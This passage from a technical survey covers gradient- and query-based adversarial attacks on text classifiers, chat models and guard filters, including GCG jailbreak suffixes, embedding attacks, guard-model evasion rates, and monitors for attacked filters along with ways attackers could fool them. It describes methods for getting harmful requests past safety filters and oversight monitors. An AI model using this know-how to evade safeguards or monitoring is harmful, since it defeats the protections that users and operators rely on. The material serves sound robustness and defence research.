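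Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produced the similarity scores, gives high scores even to random substitutions, so 0.80 is weak evidence that GBDA preserved the meaning. At least one of the published examples clearly changes it. The classifier correctly labels the original sentence, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", as contradicting a passage about official limits. When GBDA replaces "no" with "varying", a careful reader would probably no longer call the sentence a contradiction, and the classifier labels it as following from the passage.

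The team also gave people ten seconds to say which of two snippets an attack had altered. They were right 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. So most of the changes were easy to notice, though the test didn't measure whether they altered the meaning.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also has to optimise a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 30,000, that means three million scores for a text of 100 tokens, even if changing three words would be enough.

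Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had already used Gumbel noise in a different way. Their Gumbel Attack trains two networks on a whole dataset instead of optimising each text separately. One network chooses which words to change and the other chooses the replacements. The noise makes these choices smooth enough to train the networks, which can then alter a new text without any further search. Training maximises the log probability that the classifier changes its answer, with no margin loss or κ, and a fixed number of changed words replaces the distance term. Gumbel Attack was the fastest method Yang and colleagues tested, but it was much weaker than their Greedy Attack, which finds changes by querying the classifier. With two words changed in each film review, Gumbel Attack lowered a classifier's accuracy by 25% and Greedy Attack lowered it by 75%.

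### Ranking swaps with the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed their attack mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time, but the same method works for words. HotFlip estimates how much the loss J would rise if token b replaced token a:

estimated rise = (e_b − e_a) · ∇J

Here e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings, and ∇J is the gradient at that position. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. HotFlip assumes that the slope at the current token stays constant between it and the new one.

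The one-word review "awful" from the earlier example has the embedding (0, 0). Its "positive" logit is 3 below its "negative" one, and this gap closes by 5 for each unit increase in the embedding's first number, so the gradient of the margin is (5, 0). "Dreadful" is at (0.4, 0.9), which gives an estimated gain of 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, too little to reach the boundary. "Mediocre" is at (1.5, 0.2), which gives a gain of 7.5 and puts "positive" ahead by 4.5. HotFlip would therefore choose "mediocre". As in the earlier attack on this review, the calculation doesn't account for whether the new word preserves the meaning.

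HotFlip is faster than testing every replacement because it ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character replacements, and testing each one would take 13,800 passes through the network.

The estimates in the example are exact because the classifier is linear. Suppose the lead of "positive" were 5x − 4x² − 3 instead of 5x − 3, where x is the first number of the embedding. The slope at "awful" is still 5, so HotFlip makes the same estimates. But the real effect of "mediocre" is now 7.5 − 9 = −1.5, which makes the classifier more certain that the review is negative. "Dreadful" raises the lead by 1.36, so it is the better choice. The straight-line assumption is reasonable for a pixel that changes by 0.01, but much less so for a jump between two words.

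Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured how often this goes wrong in a search system that ranks passages by their similarity to a question. The swap the gradient ranked first was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore good for narrowing tens of thousands of tokens to a shortlist, but poor for making the final choice. Many later attacks, including some on generated text, use it to pick perhaps a hundred candidates and then run the model on each.

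The effect of one swap also depends on the others. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after every change and uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each stage. It treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of replacements that shift the following letters.

HotFlip keeps less of the Carlini–Wagner method than GBDA does. It raises the cross-entropy on the correct label instead of using the margin loss. With two labels, this makes little difference to how candidate changes are ranked, because the cross-entropy gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong label. Multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves their order unchanged, unless that probability rounds to zero. HotFlip also replaces the distance term and its constant c with a limit on the L0 distance, which is the number of changed characters. Its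 experiments counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label at least a chosen probability, a requirement similar to the confidence parameter κ. A probability of 0.9 guarantees that the wrong label leads by at least 2.2 logits.

### HotFlip's results and its use in training

On AG News, HotFlip fooled a character-level classifier on more than 90% of texts even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required a probability of 0.9 for the wrong label. When they required only 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one story about Soweto's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95%. Such changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

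Since HotFlip is so fast, the team could generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. To save more time, they made all the best replacements at once after a single backward pass. These are the results against an attacker who could replace characters but not insert or delete them:

| Training | Errors on unaltered text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
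| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real altered text worked better than training on altered embeddings, perhaps because most altered embeddings don't match any text an attacker could send. The attack still succeeded 69% of the time, and Ebrahimi and colleagues considered the remaining errors unacceptable. They attributed these errors mainly to the beam search, which made the attack used in testing stronger than the one used in training.

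HotFlip did far worse on a word-level classifier of film reviews when the team tried to preserve meaning by requiring each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar embedding. With one or two swaps per sentence, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Its success rate was much higher in the SemAttack study because that study allowed any replacement word.

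### Gradients compared with queries

The 2021 results suggested that an attacker with gradients had a clear advantage over one who could only send queries. Later tests have been less consistent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, which uses no gradients. Charmer first tries a test character at every position to find where the classifier is most sensitive. It then tries every single-character edit at the most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of edits.

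Charmer scores edits with Carlini and Wagner's margin but removes its lower limit, so that the scores still distinguish the best edit when several change the label. It has no κ because the search stops as soon as the classifier is wrong. Stopping early also keeps the number of edits low without a distance term.

These are the results of Abad Rocamora and colleagues for a BERT classifier on AG News. TextGrad is a faster successor to GBDA.

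| Attack | Method | Success | Characters edited | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Queries | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| Charmer, gradient version | Gradients | 86.9% | 7.3 | 0.87 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 85.9% | 55.4 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | Queries | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 42.1% | 17.8 | 0.93 |
| BERT-Attack | Queries | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 |

GBDA's original figures amount to a success rate of about 96%, and BERT-Attack's to about 89%. In the newer study the rates are 42% and 30%, probably because both attacks ran with settings that allowed much smaller changes. This would also explain why GBDA's similarity score rose from 0.80 to 0.93 and BERT-Attack's from 0.63 to 0.93. The classifier is unlikely to explain the lower rates, since both studies took their BERT classifier from the same public library. GBDA's success also varied widely between tasks in the newer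 study, from 42% on AG News to 98% on one set of sentence pairs.

The table's most informative comparison is between the two versions of Charmer, because both make character edits. The gradient version gives each candidate sentence a weight, feeds the classifier a blend of their embeddings, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, and picks the sentence with the highest weight. The other version tests real edits, which avoids the errors of a blend that matches no real sentence. The gradient version was less successful on all five datasets but faster. The difference in speed was small on AG News (8.2 seconds per text instead of 8.7) and large on one set of short texts (0.65 seconds instead of 2.5).

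A faster version of Charmer also succeeded on 94% to 97% of texts when the classifier was Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model prompted with questions such as whether a review was positive. The attack compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers as its next token, so the setup resembles an attack on a guard model.

Tests with Charmer also showed that one defence, which encodes words in a way meant to cancel out typos, had looked strong only because earlier studies limited what attacks could change. Under those limits, such as changing only lower-case English letters and never the first or last letter of a word, Charmer succeeded 0.96% of the time. Dropping the lower-case rule alone raised the rate to 98.09%. Adversarial training on Charmer's examples reduced the success of single-character attacks from 64% to 20%, but TextFooler's word replacements still succeeded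 95% of the time.

Gradients did better in *WADBERT* (2026), which tested a classifier of malicious web requests. A version of A2T, which uses gradients to find the most influential words, beat TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two other query-based attacks on both datasets. The stronger attacks tended to make larger changes, and similarity scores can't show whether an altered request would still work as an attack. GBDA is also still used as a white-box test, for example in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

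The number of queries can matter as much as the choice of attack. *LBA* (2026), a study of attacks limited to few queries, tested TextFooler on BERT with three query limits. On one dataset, TextFooler's success rate was 14% with the lowest limit, 52% with the middle one and 73% with the highest. Newer attacks can also need fewer queries. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which attacked detectors of AI-written text, the query-based attack GREATER-A needed about 63 queries per success, roughly a quarter as many as competing attacks. A company that runs its own classifier can limit queries or charge for them, but someone who has downloaded a classifier can query it as often as their hardware allows. A white-box test that uses only gradient-based attacks may therefore miss the strongest attack available.

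## Using the margin loss on models that generate text

A model that generates text classifies over and over again. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The tokens are the labels, so a 20-token answer results from 20 classifications, each with tens of thousands of labels. An attacker who wants the model to write a particular text y can add up a margin loss for each position:

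L = Σₜ max( max over j≠yₜ of Zₜ(j) − Zₜ(yₜ) , −κ )

Here yₜ is the attacker's chosen token at position t, and Zₜ(j) is the logit of token j at that position. If every chosen token has the highest logit at its position, a model that always picks the top token will write y exactly. The logits at each position depend on the earlier tokens, so attackers usually include the target text in the input. One pass through the network then gives the logits at every position, computed as if the model had already written the earlier tokens correctly.

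### Seq2Sick

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) used margin losses against models that translate or summarise. In these models, an encoder turns the input into vectors and a decoder generates the output word by word. One version of the attack tries to change the output word at every position. Its loss at each position is the original word's logit minus the highest logit of any other word, as in an untargeted attack on a classifier.

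Another version tries to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. It computes each keyword's margin loss at every position and keeps only the smallest. If a keyword's logit is 6 below the highest logit at the first position, 2 below at the second and 4 below at the third, the loss is 2, and the search tries to close the gap at the second position. Two keywords might have their smallest loss at the same position, so once a keyword has the highest logit somewhere, the attack excludes that position for the others.

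Cheng and colleagues found that with a penalty on the squared L2 distance, the attack changed almost every word of the input. They replaced it with the group lasso, which adds up the lengths of the changes to each word's embedding without squaring them. Moving one word by 1 gives a penalty of 1 under either method. Moving ten words by 0.1 each gives a penalty of 0.1 under the squared distance but 1 under the group lasso, so spreading the change over many words no longer lowers the penalty. The optimiser also shortens every word's change by a fixed amount in each round and cancels any change shorter than that, which returns most words to their original embeddings.

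Rounding was as much of a problem here as for classifiers. When Seq2Sick optimised the embeddings freely and rounded them only at the end, all 100 attempts to insert keywords into summaries failed. The attack therefore moves each embedding to the nearest real word at every iteration. It also penalises the distance to the nearest real word, which keeps the search out of regions that contain no words.

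These are the results for summaries of news sentences and for translations from English to German:

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every output word | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| Insert one keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Insert two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Insert three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

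The news sentences averaged 30 words and the sentences to be translated averaged 11.5, so getting three keywords into a translation meant changing nearly half the input.

Many of the successes are doubtful as adversarial examples. In a sentence about food shortages in North Korea, the attack replaced "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended", and the summary then included the keywords "police arrest". Both the summary and the altered sentence are nonsense, and a person would also summarise the altered sentence differently from the original. Cheng and colleagues give only weak evidence that the meaning survived. They report that a sentiment classifier's output changed for only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences, but replacing "korea" with "detectives" changes the meaning while hardly affecting the sentiment.

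The test for whether an attack changed every output word is also lenient, because it compares the outputs position by position. In one attack counted as a success, the original German translation described a child in the water and the new one described children in the water. The success rates therefore measure how easily an attacker can steer the output, but not how often the model makes a mistake.

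Cheng and colleagues concluded that these models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers because their inputs are discrete and their possible outputs are almost unlimited. The low success rate with three keywords fits that explanation, but a weak search would also produce a low rate.

### Margin loss or cross-entropy

Most attacks on large language models use cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. Summed over all positions in the target text, cross-entropy equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model generates the whole text.

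Suppose the target has two tokens, and each has only one serious competitor. The first target token leads its competitor by 3 logits, and the second trails by 2. The gradient in the table is the rate at which the loss falls as a target token's lead grows.

| | Target leads by 3 | Target trails by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss (κ = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the margin loss | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 2.13 |
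| Gradient of cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, report that the margin loss works better than cross-entropy for attacking language models. They give the same reason Carlini and Wagner gave for images, that it avoids vanishing gradients in the softmax. The example doesn't support this explanation. As in targeted attacks on images, the gradient of cross-entropy stays large while the target is unlikely. It vanishes only once the target is well ahead, when the margin loss has no gradient either.

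Small gradients would also do limited harm in this kind of attack. The team was improving GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. Like other successors to HotFlip, GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It then tries a sample of them on the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Sitawarin and colleagues found gradients only moderately useful even for the shortlist. A version that chose candidates at random still succeeded on 78% of requests to Llama 2, compared with about 90% for the version that used gradients.

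A different reason the margin loss may help is that it ignores target tokens that are already ahead. If 19 target tokens lead by 3 logits and one trails by 2, the 19 cross-entropy gradients add up to 0.90, slightly more than the 0.88 from the one token that still needs to change. With cross-entropy, much of the search can therefore go into raising leads that are already large enough.

The choice of loss can also change which replacements the attack keeps. Suppose a replacement in the two-token example cuts the first token's lead from 3 to 0.2 and reduces the second token's deficit from 2 to 1.6. The margin loss falls from 2 to 1.6, so the attack accepts the change. Cross-entropy rises from 2.18 to 2.38, so an attack using cross-entropy would reject it. Accepting the change is right if the model always picks the top token and the first token keeps its lead after later changes, but a lead of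 0.2 could easily disappear.

Cross-entropy is a better description of what happens when a chatbot chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. If each of ten target tokens has a probability just above a half, the margin loss is zero, yet the model will write all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising κ reduces this problem by requiring a clear lead at every position. Çakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, optimise blends of tokens and later convert them to real tokens. They expect a clear lead to make the result more likely to survive the conversion as well. They obtained results with both losses.

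The measured effect of the margin loss is small and inconsistent. Sitawarin and colleagues tested both losses with 50 harmful requests on each of three open chat models. They counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the target text word for word. They also tried two ways of formatting the target text, one of which suited each model better.

| Model | Better format: cross-entropy | Better format: margin loss | Other format: cross-entropy | Other format: margin loss |
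|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 90% | 96% | 22% | 84% |
| OpenChat | 76% | 80% | 54% | 36% |
| Llama 2 | 80% | 80% | 78% | 64% |

With the better format, the margin loss succeeded on three more requests out of 50 than cross-entropy on Vicuna, two more on OpenChat and no more on Llama 2. The paper describes it as generally as good as cross-entropy or better in all settings, but it did worse in two of these six comparisons. When the team added the margin loss to the original GCG without their other improvements, success on Llama 2 fell from 56% to 34% after 500 steps. After 1,000 steps it was 50%, below the 56% for cross-entropy.

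Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, made a more controlled comparison on Google's Gemma 3 by changing only the loss. They optimised text for one harmful request at a time and measured how well it worked on 100 others. The margin loss had a slightly lower median result than cross-entropy. Success meant a harmful answer rather than an exact match to a target, so this doesn't directly contradict the gains on Vicuna and OpenChat. In both studies, the choice of target text could make a much larger difference than the choice of loss usually did.

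The choice of loss should matter even less for a guard model that outputs its verdict as a single token. As with HotFlip on two labels, both losses rank possible changes in the same order, at least until the margin loss reaches its floor.

### Weak attacks or robust models

In early 2023, text attacks that worked well on classifiers mostly failed against chatbots with safety training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested GBDA and ARCA, an improved relative of HotFlip. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message to make the model write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which did. GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time on Vicuna.

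Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find its errors. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built a set of problems that they knew had solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, tried up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket if the earlier text opened one. They used continuations this rare as the attacks' goals, each with a probability of about one in a million.

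Brute force had already found a solution to every problem, but ARCA solved only 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. The problems used GPT-2, which is normally easier to attack than a model with safety training. The attacks' failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. In these models, an extra network converts the image into vectors that the language model processes much like token embeddings, so the attacker doesn't have to round the result to real words. Starting from images of random noise, the attack made every model they tested (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4) produce the chosen toxic text every time. The attack used cross-entropy, not the margin loss, so its success came from the continuous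 input.

Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text attack could also make text-only models produce harmful output. The image results couldn't establish this, because an image can produce vectors that no sequence of tokens would produce. So a model could in principle be vulnerable to image attacks but not to text attacks.

GCG appeared a month later. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the original GCG made Vicuna write the target text for 86% of requests. The earlier study tried to elicit toxic phrases instead, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Vicuna was clearly not robust to text attacks.

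Later comparisons also confirm that the early optimisers were weak. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 text optimisers on four newer models, using the same computing limit for each. HotFlip came last by a significant margin and GBDA was near the bottom, while improved versions of GCG came first. One of those versions did about as well as the original GCG even with random numbers in place of its gradients. As with the classifier attack Charmer, much of GCG's advantage over HotFlip therefore probably comes from running the model on real candidates instead of relying on the gradient's estimate.

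Text optimisers are still improving. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite published optimisers, and the new versions outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Resisting today's optimisers is therefore only provisional evidence that a model is robust, as the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues (2025) also showed.

### Attacking the embeddings directly

Someone who has a model's weights can avoid the search over tokens by running the model themselves and giving it any vectors in place of token embeddings. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added such vectors to harmful requests and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model began to comply. They used cross-entropy loss and set no limit on the size of the changes. The vectors never have to become words, so there is no rounding step.

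This attack succeeded on every request for five open chat models, including two specially trained to resist attacks. It also succeeded every time on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In the main comparison, it took just over a second per request, while the text attacks took more than 200 seconds on average.

The success rate is generous because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answer at 20 points during each search and counted a success if any answer was harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that prompting the model repeatedly during the search raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

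The attack is a useful worst-case test because every sequence of tokens is also a sequence of embeddings. If no sequence of n vectors could make a model comply, no n added tokens could either. A failed search wouldn't prove that no such vectors exist, but it would be more informative than a failed text attack because gradient descent works much better on vectors than on tokens.

A success is harder to interpret, because vectors give the attacker far more freedom than text does. In the smallest Llama 2 model, an attacker must choose each token from 32,000 options but can set each of a vector's 4,096 numbers to any value. Many successful vectors may have no counterpart in text. When Schwinn and colleagues rounded their finished vectors to the nearest tokens, the resulting text was not an effective attack.

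Schwinn and colleagues also used the attack to look for knowledge of Harry Potter in a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the books. The model answered 3.6% of 55 questions correctly without an attack and up to 30.9% with one, close to the original model's 34.5%. The 30.9% counts a question as answered if any of several attempts was right. This shows that much of the knowledge was still there, but the attack may not have been necessary to find it, since sampling 100 answers to each question without an attack reached 27.8%.

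None of this applies to a user who can only type. A chat service converts the user's text to tokens itself, so the user cannot submit a vector that matches no token. This is true even if the service runs an open model whose weights the user has downloaded. Images are an exception, because anyone who can upload one controls an input that varies almost continuously.

The attack is one of several options for someone who has the model's weights. Further training can also remove a model's safety training, and in the same study it succeeded on 88.8% of new requests after 50 steps. A single set of optimised vectors for all requests reached the same rate after 9 steps and 91.6% after 20, using about a quarter of the memory. The attack therefore reduces the computing resources needed to misuse an open model, but such misuse was already possible.

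Developers can also use embedding attacks in training, because they take much less compute than text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves for a simplified linear model that training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers an upper limit on the error that an attack on the original inputs can cause.

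The distinction between vectors and text also matters for safety filters. Anyone can download Llama Guard and look for vectors that make their own copy answer "safe", which is a demanding test of the model. To get past a copy a company runs, they would still have to find text with the same effect.

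## What attacks reveal about safety filters

Text gets past a safety filter if its score stays below the threshold that the filter's operator has chosen. For a filter with two labels, one number captures both the score and the threshold. This is the filter's margin:

margin = (unsafe logit − safe logit) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))

Here τ is the threshold, and the score equals τ when the gap between the two logits is ln(τ / (1 − τ)). The filter blocks text whose margin is zero or more and passes the rest. The last term is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and −2.2 at 0.1, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises every text's margin by 2.2 logits.

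### How far an optimised suffix moves the margin

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used GCG, a gradient-based attack, against a small filter, a DeBERTa encoder with 86 million parameters. The attack added a short optimised suffix to each harmful prompt and left the request itself unchanged. Leong reports that the suffix lowered the filter's score from 0.95 to below 0.05.

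A score s corresponds to a logit gap of ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 2.94 for a score of 0.95 and −2.94 for 0.05. The suffix therefore moved the gap by about 5.9 logits or more. These are the margins at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Margin without the suffix | Margin with the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.94 | below −2.94 |
| 0.1 | 5.14 | below −0.75 |
| 0.05 | 5.89 | below 0 |

In 20 of 22 examples that Leong checked by hand, the filter's score fell from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01, a shift of at least 7.5 logits. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 wouldn't have caught these examples, because it only requires an attack to shift the score by another 2.2 logits. Even a threshold of 0.02 would have missed them.

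A very low threshold would also flag too many harmless prompts. The same filter scored 62% of the prompts in a creative-writing collection above 0.5. Leong set these prompts aside as not truly harmless, but if even half of them were harmless, the filter would be little use to novelists at 0.5, let alone at 0.02.

The attack succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts. Two more ended below 0.5 but had started there. For the other 51, there may be no suffix of that length that works, or the search may have stopped too soon.

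### What the attacker needs besides a low score

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a guarded language model has to find a text that meets three conditions at once:

- The filter's margin for the text is negative.
- The text still asks for the same harmful thing.
- The language model acts on the request instead of refusing or misunderstanding it.

These conditions can conflict. Replacing an alarming word may lower the margin but turn the request into a different one. Heavy disguise may get a request past the filter but leave the language model unable to understand it. A suffix keeps the request intact, but the language model receives the suffix too, and its own safety training may still make it refuse. If a suffix gets past the filter half the time and the model answers one harmful request in ten, the attack succeeds 5% of the time, assuming the two events are independent. They could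 well be related, for example if the model tends to answer the same requests that the filter scores as mild.

Carlini and Wagner attacked an image classifier and a detector together by adding the detector's score to the objective. An attacker could likewise target a language model and its filter together by adding the filter's margin loss to the loss for the language model's answer. Bassani and Sanchez (*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, 2025) think suffixes that defeat both models may be plausible, because a few tokens were enough to evade the filters they tested. They didn't test such suffixes, and they point out that evading a filter doesn't by itself produce an unsafe answer. Like most studies of filters, theirs measures only evasion, so its success rates overstate how often the same attacks would succeed against a whole system.

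A filter on the model's answers adds a fourth condition, which is harder to meet. The attacker chooses every token that a prompt filter judges, but can influence the text that an output filter judges only through the prompt. The model also picks its tokens one at a time, which interrupts the gradient much as rounding to a real word does. If it samples them at random, a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Finally, the attacker can hide the purpose of a request by making it vague, but the answer must still contain the harmful information in enough detail to be useful.

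This protection is weaker if the output filter also receives the prompt, as Llama Guard 4 and Anthropic's exchange classifier do, because the attacker's suffix then reaches the filter directly. Attackers can also influence the style of the answer, and *Guarding the Meaning (2025)* describes guard models as sensitive to how a response is phrased, even without an attack. The attacks described below all target input filters, so they don't measure how much harder output filters are to fool.

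### Fifteen guard models under attack

Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models and an ordinary chat model, Mistral, which they instructed in two different ways to act as a guard. They measured how many of 100 plainly unsafe prompts each model missed. Some of their changes to the prompts used no gradients, such as typos in the keywords, disguised keywords, and indirect wording that they wrote by hand. They also adapted GCG, which uses gradients, to look for suffixes that would make each guard answer "safe".

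The table shows the share of unsafe prompts missed by Llama Guard 3 and by IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1, along with the average for all 15 guards. Llama Guard 3 was by far the most downloaded guard at the time. For typos and disguised keywords, a prompt counts as missed if any version of it got through.

| Change to the prompt | Gradient-based | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | Average of 15 |
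|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Typos, five kinds | No | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Disguised keywords, six kinds | No | 32% | 4% | 42% |
| Indirect wording | No | 32% | 6% | 30% |
| One optimised token | Yes | 54% | 13% | 45% |
| Four optimised tokens | Yes | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Granite Guardian seems much more robust than the others until the suffix reaches four tokens. IBM trained it on examples with GCG suffixes, and this training helped against very short suffixes but hardly at all against slightly longer ones.

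Bassani and Sanchez also made the same changes to 100 safe prompts. Granite Guardian flagged 1% of them in their original form but 92% when look-alike characters replaced some of the letters. Llama Guard 3 went from 0% to 21%. Granite Guardian had apparently resisted the disguises by learning to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm. That may be reasonable, since people rarely disguise an innocent question. But it also flagged between 10% and 27% of safe prompts with a typo in each keyword, even though typos are common in innocent questions.

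Another test without gradients used published templates that wrap a harmful request in a story. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of these prompts. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the template but kept its logic, and the same models missed between 29% and 98%. The researchers concluded that the models had probably seen the original template, or something similar, in training.

Leong's DeBERTa filter did much better against attacks that don't use gradients. Jailbreak templates, ready-made texts wrapped around a harmful request, changed its verdict 1% of the time. In another test, a language model rewrote each of 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times, using the filter's score as feedback, and got only one past the filter. Leong had fine-tuned the filter on a dataset with many similar jailbreaks, which may partly explain these results. The rewriting attack was also brief, and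 a longer one might get more prompts through.

### Prompts that nobody optimised

Young tested ten guard models without using gradients or search. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a plausible professional setting, such as business or research.

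This drop shows that Qwen3Guard generalises poorly to harmful prompts unlike those in the public collections. Young sent the same finished prompts to every model once and never revised them in response to a score, so the drop does not reflect an optimised attack. An attacker who searched for the filter's particular weaknesses could presumably cause a larger drop.

The two accuracy figures also come from different mixtures of prompts. The public set includes about 500 ordinary harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. By a rough estimate from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Young reports that Llama Guard 3 (8B) fell 26 points, from 51.1% to 24.8%. By the same estimate, however, Llama Guard caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19%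 and 27% of the harmful new ones. Nearly all of its apparent fall comes from the harmless conversations in the public set, which it correctly allowed.

Some of the labels are debatable. One new prompt that Young presents as hard to detect is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would want a filter to allow. Young suspects that developers may have trained their guards on the public prompts but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The guards may instead have learned the style of such prompts, or the new prompts may simply be harder.

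Young also found that two of the guard models answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11% and 14% of their responses, a failure that an ordinary classifier can't have. Some of these answers contained the harmful content that the guard was supposed to block. Young suggests that the models were falling back on their original training as chat assistants.

### Watching a filter for signs of attack

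It makes sense to monitor a filter that can fail without its operator noticing. Leong tested a monitor that compares a filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from normal traffic and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In 800 simulated runs, a stream of harmless prompts suddenly changed to mostly harmful ones. The monitor detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8% of runs. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

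The monitor usually missed successful attacks, because a suffix that fools the filter gives a harmful prompt the same low score as a harmless one. When Leong streamed 22 successful attacks through the DeBERTa filter, the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Its false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on varied harmless traffic, until Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

Leong's other monitor compares the filter with a second classifier that the attacker has not targeted. It raises an alarm when their scores differ more than they normally do on clean inputs. It caught 37 of the 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa passed when the second classifier was Llama Guard 3, and 46 when it was a moderation model with the same architecture as DeBERTa but different training. Using both classifiers caught 48, though two also produce more false alarms than one.

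An attacker with the weights of two classifiers can optimise against both. Leong tried this on two versions of a larger DeBERTa filter. Of the 13 prompts that both versions originally flagged, six got past both after the attack.

Leong also tested an attacker who tried to keep the two scores close together, so as not to trigger the alarm. This attacker minimised

f_A + λ(f_B − f_A)²

where f_A is the target filter's score, f_B is the second classifier's score, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose λ is 2 and the second classifier's score stays at 1. The total is then lowest when f_A is 0.75, because lowering it further costs more in disagreement than it gains. The attack should therefore stall above the 0.5 threshold. It failed on 14 of 20 prompts, and in nine of those the target's score ended between 0.745 and 0.758. On another pair of filters, however, it failed on only three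 of ten.

The attack stalls because of a flaw in the attacker's objective. The scores don't need to match as long as both are low. An attack using a margin loss for each classifier, like the one Carlini and Wagner used against detectors, would continue until both scores were below the threshold. The monitor is therefore most useful against attackers who don't know about it, and Leong recommends it only as a tripwire.

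Large language models can also act as the second classifier. Leong asked 20 frontier models to rate the risk of the 49 attacked prompts from 0 to 1. The 19 models that could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones gave the attacked prompts an average rating of 0.74 and harmless prompts 0.01. Removing the suffix changed the ratings little, so the models were evidently responding to the request itself. This is good evidence that the attacked prompts kept their harmful meaning, which is the second condition an attacker has to meet.

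It is much weaker evidence that frontier models are robust, because Leong optimised these suffixes against DeBERTa rather than the frontier models. Even so, adding the suffix lowered the rating from at least 0.5 to below 0.5 in 6% of prompt–model pairs. In some small tests, Leong also attacked frontier models directly by swapping tokens, without access to the weights. No rating fell below 0.5, but the longest of these tests had only ten runs, too few to rule out a success rate of up to about 31%. The models wrote the 0.74 as text. It is not a softmax probability, so converting it to a logit would not be meaningful.

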